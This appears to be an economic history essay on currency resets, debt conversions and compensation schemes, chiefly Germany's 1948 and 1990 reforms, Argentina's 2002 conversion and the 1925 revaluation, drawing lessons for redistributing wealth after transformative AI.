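# Currency Resets, Debt Cancellations and Mass Privatization: Lessons for Restructuring an Economy after Transformative AI

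## What a reset changes: money, debts and ownership

Transformative AI is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work. If it arrives, most income may go to the people who own machines and companies, and little to those who live on wages. Could a society then redistribute wealth quickly without doing itself serious harm? Nobody has faced that exact problem, but governments have often changed who owns and owes what, sometimes within days. They have replaced currencies, cancelled debts, imposed one-time wealth taxes and given citizens shares in state factories. A reset is a sudden, general change by the state in the size or ownership of existing claims, which are legal rights to money, goods or the income from an asset. Even people who lost from some resets complied with them. Other resets contributed to falls in output or led people to abandon the currency.

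The premise about AI is open to dispute, though the arithmetic of claims holds either way. Capital has historically taken between 20 and 40 percent of national income in developed countries, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel. Accumulating capital has tended to lower its return and raise wages, because extra tools add little without extra workers to use them. Machines that need no workers would remove that limit, and Trammell expects capital's share then to rise towards 100 percent. Ownership is already concentrated. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one person has everything, the American figures are 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for holdings of public company stock. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, questions whether labour's share will really go to zero and whether a global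 capital tax would then be the only remedy. The argument depends on many separate factors, including how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax.

### Five balance sheets

A nominal claim is a right to a fixed number of currency units, such as a deposit, a bond or a mortgage. A real claim is ownership of something whose price can move, such as land, a house or shares in a business. Most households and firms have some of each, and the effect of a reset on them depends on the mix.

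The example economy has five parties and a currency called the crown. The saver has a bank deposit and some banknotes. The homeowner has a house and a mortgage, and the factory owner has a factory and a business loan. The bank lends to the homeowner, the factory owner and the state. The state owns public property and owes money on its bonds and, in a looser sense, on the banknotes. All figures are in thousands of crowns.

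| Party | Real assets | Nominal assets | Nominal debts | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | 0 | 130 (deposit 120, notes 10) | 0 | 130 |
| Homeowner | 150 | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| Bank | 0 | 150 (mortgage 80, factory loan 40, state bond 30) | 120 | 30 |
| Factory owner | 200 | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| State | 90 | 0 | 40 (bond 30, notes 10) | 50 |
| Total | 440 | 280 | 280 | 440 |

The two nominal columns have the same total because every nominal claim is one person's asset and another's debt. These claims cancel out, leaving a house, a factory and some public property. In accounting terms, changing the nominal claims affects only who has a claim on those three things, not the economy's total wealth.

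### Dividing everything by the same number

Suppose the state removes two zeros from the crown. This is called a redenomination, and it divides every price, wage, deposit and debt by 100. A monthly wage of 2,000 crowns becomes 20. The saver's 130,000 crowns become 1,300, which is still 65 months' wages, and the homeowner still owes 40 months' wages.

In general, a party's real wealth is q + (A − D)/P, where q is the real things it owns, measured in goods, A is the money others owe it, D is the money it owes, and P is the price level. Dividing A, D and P all by 100, or by any other number, leaves real wealth unchanged because the number cancels.

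Economists call this neutrality. Lucas (1996), in *Nobel Lecture*, traces the idea to David Hume, who in 1752 compared a change in the quantity of coin to a merchant rewriting his account books in Roman numerals. Hume also argued that replacing every gold guinea in England with twenty-one silver shillings would leave trade and interest rates unchanged. Lucas found some of Hume's examples a little magical, because in them gold vanishes overnight or every man wakes up with an extra five pounds in his pocket. Real money reaches some people before others, and conclusions about its effects seem to depend critically on how the change comes about. Giving every man five pounds also differs from changing the units, because it doubles the money of a man who had five pounds, adds only 1% to the money of one who had five hundred, and leaves everyone's debts unchanged.

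Syria's currency reset is close to a pure redenomination. On 1 January 2026 the country began exchanging 100 old pounds for one new pound. According to The New Arab's *New Syrian currency launched in bid to stabilise shattered economy*, bank balances converted automatically, the exchange was free, and all salaries, prices and financial obligations had to be converted at the official rate. Officials said the money supply would not change.

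Rounding still causes small losses. In a central bank example reported in 961today's *المركزي السوري يضع ضوابط استبدال وتسعير الليرة الجديدة مع بدء تداولها*, two items at 6.3 new pounds each come to 12.6, and the buyer pays 13, about 3 percent too much. Rounding up by a fraction of a pound is trivial on a mortgage but matters more to someone who buys bread every day.

Exchange rules can transfer far more wealth than rounding does. When Zimbabwe took three zeros off its dollar in 2006, the authorities confiscated many trillions in old notes. IWPR's *Zimbabwe Reins in Runaway Currency* reported that 90 percent of Zimbabweans kept their banknotes at home, and most people, especially the rural poor, had no bank account. Better-off holders rushed to spend, and the real price of petrol in Bulawayo doubled within a week. In the five-party economy, this amounts to cancelling the saver's 10,000 crowns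 in notes and leaving the deposit alone. The state owes 10,000 less, and whoever held the notes bears the loss. Such cases seem to be the exception. Mas (1995), in *Things Governments Do to Money*, reviewed fifty years of currency reforms and found that only a small fraction involved a hidden confiscation. Most of the others came after hyperinflation had already wiped out people's savings.

### Different rates for different claims

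Now suppose the state sets the conversion rate, meaning the number of old crowns exchanged for one new crown, at 1 for wages and prices but 10 for nominal claims (deposits, notes, bonds and loans). The saver loses 117,000 crowns of purchasing power and the bank loses 27,000. The homeowner gains 72,000 because the mortgage falls by 90% in real terms, and the factory owner and the state gain 36,000 each. Losses and gains both total 144,000.

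In the formula, converting assets at rate a, debts at rate b and prices at rate p turns real wealth into q + (p/a)(A/P) − (p/b)(D/P). If all three rates are equal, real wealth doesn't change. Any difference between them redistributes wealth, and people who own things and owe money gain the most. West Germany's 1948 reform worked broadly like this. Mayer and Schnabl (2021) argue in *How to Escape from the Debt Trap* that any currency reform that suddenly cuts a large part of private monetary assets is in essence a partial or complete default by the state.

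A government can get the same result through inflation, without a decree. If prices rise tenfold and nominal claims stay fixed, A/P and D/P shrink to a tenth, as in the conversion. Doepke and Schneider (2006) found that a moderate inflation like that of the 1970s would redistribute a substantial amount of American wealth, because inflation affects every nominal position, not only cash. Inflation is slower and less visible than a conversion. Because a conversion has a set date and an identifiable official who signed it, the people who lose from it can more easily challenge it in court.

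Converting deposits at a higher rate than loans can also cause bank losses, as it did in Argentina in 2002. Argentines had saved and borrowed heavily in dollars while the peso was worth one dollar. After that link broke, the government converted each dollar of private bank loans into 1 peso and each dollar of deposits into 1.4 pesos. In an example from the French research institute CEPII, a bank with 100 dollars of loans and 100 dollars of deposits ends up with assets of 100 pesos, liabilities of 140 pesos and a loss of 40 pesos.

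If the bank from the table were in that position, with all its loans and deposits in dollars, its private loans would stay at 120. Loans to the state also converted at 1.4, so the bond would rise to 42, while deposits would rise to 168. The bank had a cushion of 30 and would now be 6 short of what it owes. The IMF, the international lender to governments in payment crises, judged that the measure merely shifted the burden of devaluation from debtors to banks and then to taxpayers, who stood behind about 9 billion dollars of compensation bonds. Depositors hardly felt favoured, since the 1.4 pesos they got for each dollar bought about 39 cents at the market rate of around 3.6 pesos that held from May, before an adjustment for inflation. Those who spent their money at home lost less, because local prices rose much less than the dollar did.

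### The five operations

Converting money at chosen rates is one of five operations that governments have used. The next table shows how four of them, and the neutral redenomination for comparison, change the same starting position. Figures are net worth in thousands of crowns at the old prices.

| Party | Before | Everything ÷ 100 | Claims at 10 to 1 | Mortgage cancelled | State property given out | 10% levy on the three owners |
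|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | 130 | 130 | 13 | 80 | 160 | 117 |
| Homeowner | 70 | 70 | 142 | 150 | 100 | 63 |
| Bank | 30 | 30 | 3 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Factory owner | 160 | 160 | 196 | 160 | 190 | 144 |
| State | 50 | 50 | 86 | 50 | −40 | 86 |

Cancelling a debt can impose losses on the lender's own creditors as well as on the lender. If the homeowner's mortgage of 80 is cancelled, the bank can absorb only 30 of the loss with its own capital. The other 50 comes out of the saver's deposit unless the state covers it.

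Distributing ownership leaves every debt in place. Here the state splits its property equally among the saver, the homeowner and the factory owner, and each gains 30. The state still owes 40 and has only its power to tax to back the debt.

A capital levy is a wealth tax presented as a one-off. At 10 percent it brings the state 36, the same as the state gained from the ten-to-one conversion, but the saver pays 13 of it instead of losing 117. How much the state needs and who provides it are separate choices, though debate about resets tends to treat them as one. The table doesn't show the practical difficulty of paying the levy. The factory owner owes 16 but has no cash, and so must borrow, sell part of the business or hand over shares.

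The table has no column for replacing a failed currency because savers have already lost their money's value by then. If prices have risen a thousandfold, the saver's 130,000 crowns buy what 130 once did, and removing three zeros restores none of the loss. The replacement can only give people money they are willing to hold until next month.

The factory owner's row is the most relevant to an economy after transformative AI. Converting money at ten to one made the factory owner richer, and cancelling the mortgage had no effect on the owner. If income comes to depend on owning the factory, only the share distribution and the levy address that ownership. This share distribution works only because the state had property to give away.

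### Judging whether a reset worked

A reset is legitimate if most people, including many who lose by it, obey it and do not later try to reverse it. It is ruinous if it helps to cause a fall in output, abandonment of the currency or lasting distrust. The evidence for these judgments includes compliance, attempts at reversal, surveys, output and continued use of the currency, and it can conflict.

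Compliance is the easiest to count. Syria's central bank had replaced 63 percent of the old notes by the end of May, according to Central Banking's *Syria extends deadline for exchanging old currency*. The figure was roughly 80 percent when the notes ceased to be legal tender at the end of July, according to Arab News' *Syria’s old Assad-era banknotes lose legal tender status in currency overhaul* (2026). By December the governor put it at 98 percent, according to the state news agency's *Syria advances monetary reforms, moves to reconnect with global banking system* (Ali, 2026). All three numbers come from the central bank. The old notes were also about to become worthless, so people would have exchanged them whatever they thought of the government. Compliance is better evidence of their views where they could have refused without losing much, for example by keeping their savings in dollars.

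Argentina's conversion of dollar deposits into pesos had different results on different tests. It did badly on reversal, because depositors went to court in large numbers and won orders that made banks pay out dollar deposits at the market rate. But while people apparently rejected what the state had done to their savings, they went on using its money. CEPII found that Argentines went back to quoting wages and prices in pesos even while they were demonstrating against their government and talking openly about hyperinflation. In earlier decades, sellers had often set prices in dollars and translated them into pesos at the day's rate. Exchange controls and frozen accounts narrowed the alternatives in 2002, which weakens the evidence, but these measures could not stop people from thinking in dollars.

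Surveys can measure consent directly, unlike queues or lawsuits. But they exist only for fairly recent resets, and people may answer differently in the first week than they would after ten years. For older resets, researchers have to rely on petitions, court records and elections, which overrepresent people with the time and money to complain.

The conversion's effect on output is the hardest to judge. Argentina's economy shrank by about 11 percent in 2002, but the slump began before the government announced the conversion rates on 3 February 2002. GDP had already fallen by 4.5 percent in 2001, and industrial production that December was 18 percent lower than a year earlier. The conversion probably deepened the slump, since the IMF holds it responsible for choking off new bank credit, but these figures don't show how much of the 11 percent decline it caused.

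Growth after a reset is likewise weak evidence that the reset helped. Governments seldom reset claims in good times. They do it after a war or a collapse, when growth would follow almost any policy, and they usually make several changes at once. West Germany freed prices alongside its 1948 conversion, as Mayer and Schnabl point out, so the boom that followed cannot be credited to the conversion alone. Lucas gives a clearer example of how much circumstances matter. Every major American depression between 1867 and 1960 came with a large contraction in the money supply. Yet the reforms that ended four European hyperinflations after the First World War slowed money growth far more sharply, without an unusually large fall in output. Thomas Sargent, who studied those reforms, thought people had seen the accompanying budget repairs and expected the change to last.

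A transfer between debtors and creditors can raise or lower output, even though one side gains exactly what the other loses. *Inflation as a Redistribution Shock* models the American economy and finds a persistent loss of output, mostly because borrowers are younger than lenders and the two groups react differently, so that overall people work less and save more. Pallotti proposes that the same kind of transfer has supported American spending since the pandemic, because debtors may spend more of an extra dollar than creditors do. Both could be right over different periods, in which case the measured effect depends on when the measurement ends. Crediting a reset with growth requires comparing the economy with a similar one that did not reset, or comparing people within one economy whom the rules treated differently.

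## Converting savings, debts and wages at different rates: Germany in 1948 and 1990

Germany has changed its money three times on terms that treated wages, savings and debts differently. The western occupation zones did so in June 1948, the Soviet zone followed within days on different terms, and in 1990 East Germans exchanged their marks for West German ones at different rates again. The three cases also differ in many other ways, but few countries offer a closer comparison.

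### Plenty of money and little to buy

The Reichsmark failed without the runaway inflation that usually destroys a currency. The Nazi government froze prices in 1936 and wages in 1938, then paid for rearmament and war largely by borrowing and printing money. *The Audit of Defeat*, a history of the occupied economy, puts the money in circulation at under 6 billion Reichsmarks (RM) in 1932 and 73 billion in 1945. With little to buy, people left their pay in savings accounts. The savings banks, which held 123 billion RM in deposits by 1944, lent the money to the state, so much of it financed the war, though few savers had chosen this.

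The price freeze hid the effect of the growing money stock. *The 1948 Currency Reform* (Tribe 2001) reproduces figures showing that the money stock more than tripled between 1939 and 1944, while wholesale prices rose by 10 percent and national income barely moved. Economists connect these quantities with the equation MV = PY, where M is the money stock, V is how many times a year the average mark changes hands, P is the price level and Y is real output. Because M more than tripled while PY barely changed, V fell to about a third of its earlier level, from 1.67 to 0.5. People held money because they could not spend it. Tribe concludes that the danger after the war was less the quantity of money than a sudden rush to spend it.

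The Allies kept the price freeze because they feared a repeat of the 1923 hyperinflation. Output had dropped to less than half its pre-war level, so few goods were available at official prices. A skilled worker in Hamburg earned about 10 RM a day, and a single cigarette could cost 40 RM on the black market. People used cigarettes as money. Farmers refused to deliver food to the rationing system even when armed soldiers accompanied the officials.

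Firms behaved much like the farmers. By early 1948 barter made up more than half of all deals between industrial companies, although the rules forbade it, and firms spent a sixth of their revenue on goods to hand out to their workers. Many held enough raw materials for a year's production. The frozen prices also distorted what firms produced. After 1945 officials priced new products closer to their real value, which made them more profitable to produce. Although the country was short of bricks, employment in the American zone grew fastest in glass, chinaware and entertainment instruments.

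### The rules of June 1948

The three western military governments announced the reform on Friday 18 June 1948, and it took effect that Sunday. Each resident could exchange up to 60 RM in notes for Deutsche Marks (DM) at one to one (German History in Documents and Images, *Extracts from the British Military Government Law No. 61*, 1948), receiving 40 DM at once and the other 20 within two months. Sixty marks was about a week's pay. Tribe thinks that many poorer families in the cities did not have 60 RM per person and so received less, contrary to the popular story that everybody started again with the same 40 marks.

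From Monday, wages, rents and prices were converted at 1:1, so a weekly wage of 60 RM became 60 DM. People had until 26 June to surrender their remaining notes and declare their bank balances, and a moratorium covered Reichsmark debts for the week.

Savers learned the main conversion rate only then. A further law, in force from 27 June, converted bank balances and debts at 10 to 1, with an exception for social insurance. Half of each converted balance went into a free account and half into a blocked one, with rules for the blocked half to follow within 90 days. In October the authorities cancelled 70 percent of the blocked money, released 20 percent and reserved 10 percent for investment. For every 100 RM, a saver got 5 DM from the free half, 1 DM released from the blocked half and 0.5 DM reserved for investment, which made the final rate 100 to 6.5.

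In effect, only people without savings got their cash allotment of 60 DM at 1:1. Anyone with enough money in the bank had to give up another 540 RM per head, so they paid 600 RM in all for the 60 DM, the same 10 to 1 rate as for everything else.

The reform also voided the debt of the Reich, the German national government. *When the Deutsch Mark Was in Short Supply* (Grünbacher 2017) puts this debt at about 380 billion RM in 1945. Banks that had lent to the Reich lost those assets. Suppose a bank owed its depositors 1,000 RM and had lent 900 RM to the Reich and 100 RM to homebuyers. After the reform, it owes depositors 65 DM, the homebuyers owe it 10 DM, and the Reich owes it nothing, so it is 55 DM short. Germany's regional states covered such shortfalls by giving the banks new interest-bearing claims on the states. In this example, taxpayers end up owing 55 DM where the Reich had owed 900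 RM, and the depositors have absorbed most of the difference.

### A saver, a homeowner and a factory owner

The table applies these rules to three invented people. The saver lives alone. The house, factory and stock keep their old prices because prices carried over at 1:1.

| | Net worth before (RM) | Net worth after (DM) |
|---|---|---|
| Saver: notes 60, bank account 10,000 | 10,060 | 675 |
| Homeowner: house 20,000, mortgage 10,000 | 10,000 | 19,000 |
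| Factory owner: factory and stock 120,000, bank balance 30,000, loan 40,000 | 110,000 | 117,950 |

The saver exchanges the 60 RM in notes, has 540 RM deducted from the account for the allotment, and converts the remaining 9,460 RM at 6.5 percent into 615 DM. Measured in a skilled worker's pay, the savings shrink from more than three years to eleven weeks. The homeowner's mortgage falls from 10,000 RM to 1,000 DM while wages and rents stay the same, so 17 weeks' pay clears a debt that used to take 167 weeks. The factory owner loses 28,050 on the bank balance and gains 36,000 on the loan.

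These sums exaggerate what the saver lost in June 1948. At black market prices, 10,000 RM would have bought 250 cigarettes, or three radios. The money had been failing for years, and the reform made final a loss that people could still hope to recover. Debtors did gain from the reform. Their mortgages were a light burden only while the money stayed worthless, and converting them at 1:1, like wages, would have made them real debts again. The Allies converted them at 10 to 1 instead. Burden equalization, a scheme West Germany adopted in 1952, taxed owners to compensate people who had lost their property.

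The table doesn't show that the factory owner's stock was worth more than its frozen price, or that after the reform the owner could sell it for money that people wanted.

### Designing the reform in secret

Edward Tenenbaum, a financial adviser on the staff of the American military governor Lucius Clay, did the most to shape the conversion and carry it out, according to *D-Mark* (Abelshauser, Sudrow and colleagues, 2018). Germans often credit the reform to Ludwig Erhard, the economic administrator of the combined British and American zones (the Bizone), but he had little to do with the conversion itself. German experts joined only after the main decisions had been made. From 21 April 1948 they worked on the details under strict isolation in an American barracks near Kassel.

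The rate of 10 to 1 came from an American plan of April 1946, which compared Germany's money and output with those of 1938. British officials had already called an earlier proposal of 5 to 1 draconian. They preferred to let prices rise first, by up to 100 percent, and then convert at 2 or 3 to 1. The Americans dismissed this. Tribe doubts that so deep a cut was necessary. The velocity figures give grounds for that doubt, since a large stock of money does little harm if people are content to hold it. But nobody could know in advance whether they would be, and a government that cuts too little may have to repeat the conversion.

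The four occupying powers roughly agreed on the need for a cut but disagreed over where to print the new notes. The Soviet side wanted to print some of them in Leipzig, in its zone. The Americans had reason to be nervous, because the Soviet Union had earlier received plates for the Allies' occupation marks and printed an unknown quantity, and the American government had paid out some 160 million dollars redeeming marks from its own soldiers. Late in 1947, after rumours that the Soviets were preparing a separate currency, Clay had the new notes printed secretly in the United States. They arrived in 23,000 unmarked steel crates and were stored in the cellar of the old Reichsbank building in Frankfurt.

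The Allies kept the date and terms of the reform secret. Germans had expected some kind of reform for years, and more than 250 proposals had circulated since 1945. If people know that their money will lose nine tenths of its value on a particular day, they will spend it before then, and sellers will hold back their goods. Even a general expectation of reform had some of this effect. Spicka's *Origins of the Social Market Economy and the Currency Reform of 1948* describes people who, in the last days of the Reichsmark, bought enough glaze for 2,800 cakes, or hundreds of marks' worth of aspirin, bath salts and rat poison.

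The secrecy continued after the reform. Households seem to have believed through the summer that half their converted savings were waiting in the blocked account, and they spent the free half. Family accounts worth 80 billion RM had become 4.5 billion DM, and within three months spending had reduced them to 300 million. The October decision then cancelled most of the blocked money. Surprise served a purpose in June, when it prevented a rush to get rid of money, but its purpose in October is harder to see, because savers could not withdraw the blocked money anyway.

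### Free prices, frozen wages

Cutting the quantity of money made the new mark scarce, but the mark could not be useful as long as ration cards and official prices still determined who got what. On 18 June the Bizone's Economic Council passed a law that let Erhard lift controls. Straight after the currency reform, before the Allies had approved, he announced that about 400 kinds of goods were free of them. When the military governor objected that he had altered the price controls, Erhard reportedly replied, "I have not altered them. I have abolished them." According to Spicka, 90 percent of price controls had gone by July. Rents, basic foods, coal and steel stayed under control, as did wages until early November.

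Shop windows filled overnight. Firms and traders sold their hoarded goods at a good profit to people who had gone without for years. Workers and refugees had only their frozen wages and the allotment to spend, and prices kept climbing through the autumn. On 12 November 1948 the trade unions called a 24-hour general strike against profiteering. Erhard narrowly survived two votes of no confidence.

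The new central bank tightened credit, households had run out of savings to spend, and by the end of the year prices were falling. In December 36 percent of West Germans still expected prices to rise, but by March only 7 percent did. Unemployment lasted longer, as firms let go of the surplus workers they had kept while they could pay them in worthless money. It rose from 442,000 in June 1948 to 937,000 in January 1949 and 2 million in February 1950, about one worker in eight.

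Opinion polls show that most people accepted the reform even though they thought it unfair. Shortly after the reform, 71 percent of those asked were satisfied that it had happened, and in July 74 percent were. Also in July, 79 percent said that it had favoured some groups too much, and most of them named businessmen. By October, 43 percent found life easier than before and 37 percent found it harder. People may have accepted the reform partly because the alternative was so bad. Before the reform, 54 percent of people in the American zone named finding food as their main worry, and by July only 19 percent did.

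The harsh rate also did slower damage by removing most of the savings from which banks make long-term loans. Grünbacher found that in the first year of the D-Mark, firms financed 77 percent of investment from their own profits or with short-term credit. In September 1949, a public reconstruction bank offered tax-free housing bonds, hoping to raise 300 million DM, but sold only 8 million DM worth. This may reflect a lack of savings more than distrust of the issuer. Either way, long-term funds were scarce for coal mines, which still had to sell at controlled prices and could not rely on profits to finance investment.

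### Did the reform raise output?

Full shop windows prove little about production, because the goods in them may have been made months earlier. The official index of industrial output in the Bizone rose by 30 percent between the second and third quarters of 1948. People long took this increase as proof that the reform had started the German economic miracle.

The economic historian Werner Abelshauser argued in 1975 that much of the jump was a statistical illusion. Before the reform, firms had hidden part of their output from the rationing offices to barter it or hold it until they could sell it for better money, and afterwards they no longer needed to. Abelshauser estimated true output from industry's use of electricity, which firms could not hoard. He took the ratio of output to electricity in the third quarter of 1948, when he thought firms were reporting honestly, and applied it to the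 earlier quarters, with a 7 percent allowance for winter. The last estimate in the table is by Albrecht Ritschl, who used the same method.

| Period | Industrial electricity (million kWh a month) | Official output (1936 = 100) | Estimate from electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 1947 | 1,416 | 44.7 | 50.1 |
| Jan–Mar 1948 | 1,518 | 48.3 | 53.7 |
| Apr–Jun 1948 | 1,499 | 50.3 | 57.0 |
| Jul–Sep 1948 | 1,717 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
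| Oct–Nov 1948 | 1,870 | 75.0 | 66.1 |

On these estimates, output rose by 15 percent over the summer, half the official figure. Ritschl (1985), in *Die Währungsreform von 1948 und der Wiederaufstieg der westdeutschen Industrie*, then applied the same method to October and November 1948, when firms no longer had a motive to hide anything. It gives 66.1, while the official index stood at 75.0. Dropping the winter allowance raises the estimate to 71.1, which is still too low. Industry was getting more output from each unit of electricity over time, so a ratio from the summer overstates spring output.

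Ritschl also looked at electricity use alone, which Abelshauser assumed nobody had falsified. Between January and November 1948, it grew about three times as fast after the reform as before it, though Ritschl advises caution with only eleven monthly figures. Abelshauser's own estimates, which allow for the output he supposed firms had hidden, also show growth speeding up, from 7 percent and 6 percent in the two quarters before the reform to 15 percent in the quarter after it.

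The French zone helps show what may have caused this. It received the new money on the same day but at first kept its rationing and price controls. Once Ritschl corrected for the number of working days in each month, he found no break in its output trend. Output in the Bizone, which had both new money and free prices, surged in the autumn and then stalled early in 1949. By the middle of that year the French zone had nearly caught up.

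The comparison between the two zones is imperfect. Low water in the reservoirs cut the French zone's electricity in late 1948, and its occupiers had taken more out of the local economy. The French zone may have caught up because free prices had only brought forward growth that was coming anyway, or because it grew faster once its own controls began to be lifted. Still, the comparison makes it difficult to attribute the growth to the conversion alone.

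*The Audit of Defeat* summarizes Christoph Buchheim's explanation of how free prices could raise output in factories that already had machines and workers. Under fixed prices, a firm had reason to produce only enough to obtain raw materials and keep its skilled staff. Anything beyond that went into stock or barter. Once money could buy materials again, firms no longer needed the stocks, so they sold them and turned to producing for customers. Some of the gain came from goods that firms expecting a reform had held back in early 1948.

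In Abelshauser and colleagues' collection, Abelshauser still maintains that recovery began in the autumn of 1947 and that the reform did not speed it up much. He has strong evidence on why recovery was possible. German industry had about 20 percent more plant in 1945 than in 1936, despite the bombing, and by 1948 the Bizone's potential workforce was nearly 18 percent larger. Transport had been the worst obstacle, but the Allies had largely repaired the railways by the end of 1947. Abelshauser grants, however, that a stable currency was necessary for recovery, though not sufficient, so the disagreement is smaller than the titles in the debate suggest. The best reading seems to be that growth had already started, that new money and free prices together sped it up for some months, and that neither would have done much in a country without usable factories.

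### The Soviet zone's kinder rates

Reichsmarks that had become worthless in the west could still be spent in the east, so the Soviet authorities had to act quickly. They announced their own reform on 23 June. Because they had no new notes ready, they had coupons glued onto the old ones.

Wages and prices again converted at 1:1, and the basic rate for money was again 10:1, but small sums were treated differently. Each person could exchange 70 RM in cash at 1:1. Savings deposits converted at 1:1 up to 100 RM, at 5:1 up to 1,000 RM and at 10:1 up to 5,000 RM. Above that, officials investigated where the money had come from and could confiscate war profits or the proceeds of black market trade.

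Excluding the cash allotments, a saver with 1,000 RM ended up with 65 DM in the west. In the east, the same savings became 280 marks if the rates worked like tax brackets, or 200 if the 5 to 1 rate applied to the whole sum. The western Allies could have done something similar. Small accounts hold little of a country's money, so giving them a better rate would have added little to the money supply, and a slightly worse rate for large accounts would have offset it.

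However, the eastern scheme was less generous than its rates suggest. The Soviet authorities had closed the old banks in 1945 and never reopened them, so the better terms mostly helped people who had managed to save since then. State-owned firms kept their balances at 1:1. Zschaler (1997), in *Die vergessene Währungsreform*, judges the whole operation "hardly professional". Rationing also continued, so eastern savers had less freedom than western savers to spend the extra marks they kept. The investigations of large balances gave officials wide discretion over who counted as a profiteer, which a flat rate, though crude, would have avoided.

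### Converting wages in 1990

Tribe recalls that when communist rule in East Germany collapsed, politicians who wanted a quick change to markets looked to 1948 as a model. On 1 July 1990, three months before the two states united, the D-Mark replaced the East German mark. This time the government protected savers. Under the treaty between the two states, most adults could convert up to 4,000 marks of savings at 1:1, people aged about 60 and over up to 6,000, and children up to 2,000. Savings above these limits and most debts converted at 2:1, while wages, pensions and rents converted at 1:1.

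An East German of 40 with 10,000 marks in the bank received 7,000 DM, whereas the West German saver of 1948 had received 675. A homeowner who owed 10,000 marks now owed 5,000 DM. Because deposits were converted at a better average rate than loans, the banks' liabilities exceeded their assets, as would happen in Argentina in 2002, and the state again covered the difference by giving the banks claims on itself.

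The trouble in 1990 came from wages, although their conversion rate was nominally the same as in 1948. The D-Mark was new in 1948, so the Allies could choose an exchange rate that suited German wages and prices, and they set it at 30 cents. Whether a worker earned 60 or 600 D-Marks a week therefore made no difference to German competitiveness, as long as prices moved in step. By 1990 the D-Mark was already traded on world markets and was the currency of an efficient economy. Converting East German wages into D-Marks fixed the cost of eastern labour relative to western labour, and East Germany no longer had its own exchange rate that could fall.

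By the late 1980s East German exporters spent on average about 4.4 marks to earn one D-Mark in the West. Such a firm could survive while the state exchanged its earnings at that rate, but once its costs were converted at 1:1, it would spend 4.40 DM to earn 1 DM. Cheaper western materials narrowed the gap somewhat, but many firms could not cover wages from their sales. Halving their old debts did not help much, since they were losing money on each month's production. Eastern industrial output fell by roughly half within the year, and about a third of eastern jobs disappeared over the next few years.

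It is hard to say how much of this the conversion rate caused. West Germany's central bank had advised 2 to 1 for wages as well, and East Germans protested in the streets when they heard. At 1 to 1, eastern workers earned roughly a third of western pay. At 2 to 1, they would have earned about a sixth, giving them more reason to move west across the open border, as hundreds of thousands already had. Unions and employers also raised eastern wages steeply in the months after the conversion, so a lower starting point might not have lasted. Eastern firms also lost customers for reasons unconnected with wages. East Germans wanted western cars and coffee, and trading partners in the Soviet bloc soon had to pay in hard currency and stopped buying.

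A lower rate for wages might therefore have saved fewer jobs than the arithmetic implies. The generous rate for savings did not cause the same damage, because workers' bank balances do not affect a firm's monthly costs. The government could have kept the savings terms and temporarily subsidized wages openly from the budget, so that firms paid less than workers received. It still had to pay for unemployment benefits, early retirement and decades of transfers to the east.

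## Compensating the losers afterwards: Germany's 1925 revaluation and 1952 burden equalization

In 1990 East German savers got favourable terms on the day of the conversion. Germans who lost their savings in the inflation of 1923 or the reform of 1948 had to fight for compensation afterwards, and both times they recovered only part of what they had lost. The first settlement helped turn many of them against the parties that had passed it, while the second provoked much less lasting anger. The sums involved explain only some of that difference.

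### "A mark is a mark"

German law treated all marks as equal, regardless of what they could buy. Someone who had borrowed 10,000 marks against a house in 1913 could clear the debt with 10,000 paper marks, and by November 1923 one gold mark was worth a trillion paper marks. A lender repaid at that point got back almost nothing, while the borrower kept the house.

On 28 November 1923, days after the government had stabilized the currency, Germany's highest civil court, the Reichsgericht, rejected this principle. A borrower wanted to use paper marks to pay off a pre-war mortgage on land in the former colony of South West Africa. The judges held that the civil code's duty to perform contracts in good faith could override the face value of the debt. The lender could therefore ask for more, with the amount depending on the circumstances of the case. When the government considered banning such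 claims, the association of the court's judges warned in January 1924 that courts might refuse to apply the ban.

Case-by-case revaluation would have buried the courts in lawsuits, so the government set a general rate. An emergency decree of February 1924 restored private mortgages and company bonds to 15 percent of their gold value and postponed the public debt until Germany had settled its war reparations. Creditors were furious. The conservative German National People's Party campaigned that year for far better terms, entered the government, and in July 1925 helped to pass two laws with these rates:

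| Claim | Share of original gold value restored |
|---|---|
| Mortgages | 25% |
| Company bonds | 15%, plus profit-sharing rights worth up to 10% for long-standing holders |
| Savings bank deposits | at least 12.5% |
| Public bonds held since before July 1920 | 12.5%, repaid by lottery over 30 years |
| Public bonds bought later | 2.5%, without interest until Germany had settled reparations |
| Ordinary bank accounts | nothing |

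The lender of 1913 could now claim 2,500 marks, though borrowers did not have to repay the principal before 1932. *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2018* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick, 2022) puts the general rate for reinstated debts at 20 percent. It puts the loss on savings and similar assets between 1913 and 1927 at around 85 percent.

The settlement was generous compared with what creditors held in November 1923, but they judged it against what the court had seemed to promise them. They could also see that the state, which had printed the money and was the largest debtor, had given itself better terms than it gave homeowners with mortgages. The historian Michael Hughes argues in *Paying for the German Inflation* (1988) that the settlement lost the established parties the trust of many middle-class voters. In 1926 creditors founded their own party, the Reich Party for People's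 Rights and Revaluation. It won only 1.6 percent of the vote and two seats in 1928, so few people voted on this grievance alone, and the Depression later did far more to destroy the republic. But the party's small share of the vote may understate how many people had stopped trusting the larger parties.

### Four years of argument

The currency law of June 1948 required German legislatures to settle compensation by the end of that year. German planners had wanted to compensate people at the same time as the conversion, but the Allies refused. According to Hauser's *Zwei deutsche Lastenausgleiche* (2010), the Allies did not even want the word *Lastenausgleich* (burden equalization) to appear in the stopgap law that followed in 1949.

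The claimants were far more varied than the creditors of the 1920s. By 1950 about eight million expellees had reached West Germany, mostly from Germany's former eastern territories and from German settlements in eastern Europe. Others had lost homes and businesses to bombing, and savers had lost nine tenths of their money in the conversion. Politicians disagreed over whether to pay people in proportion to what they had owned or according to need. Paying according to need would have treated the former owner of an estate much like a former farmhand.

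Der Leuchtturm's *Equalization of Burdens Means Equalization of Wealth* (1948), a magazine commentary, took the most radical position, that if the war had cost the nation 80 percent of its wealth, everyone should give up 80 percent of theirs. Its main objection was to paying compensation out of future production, because that production would belong to the people who worked for it, and "the costs of the war must be borne by the living". Defenders of the existing owners called an immediate division of wealth economically impossible. It is true that factories are hard to divide physically, but the state could have taken shares in them.

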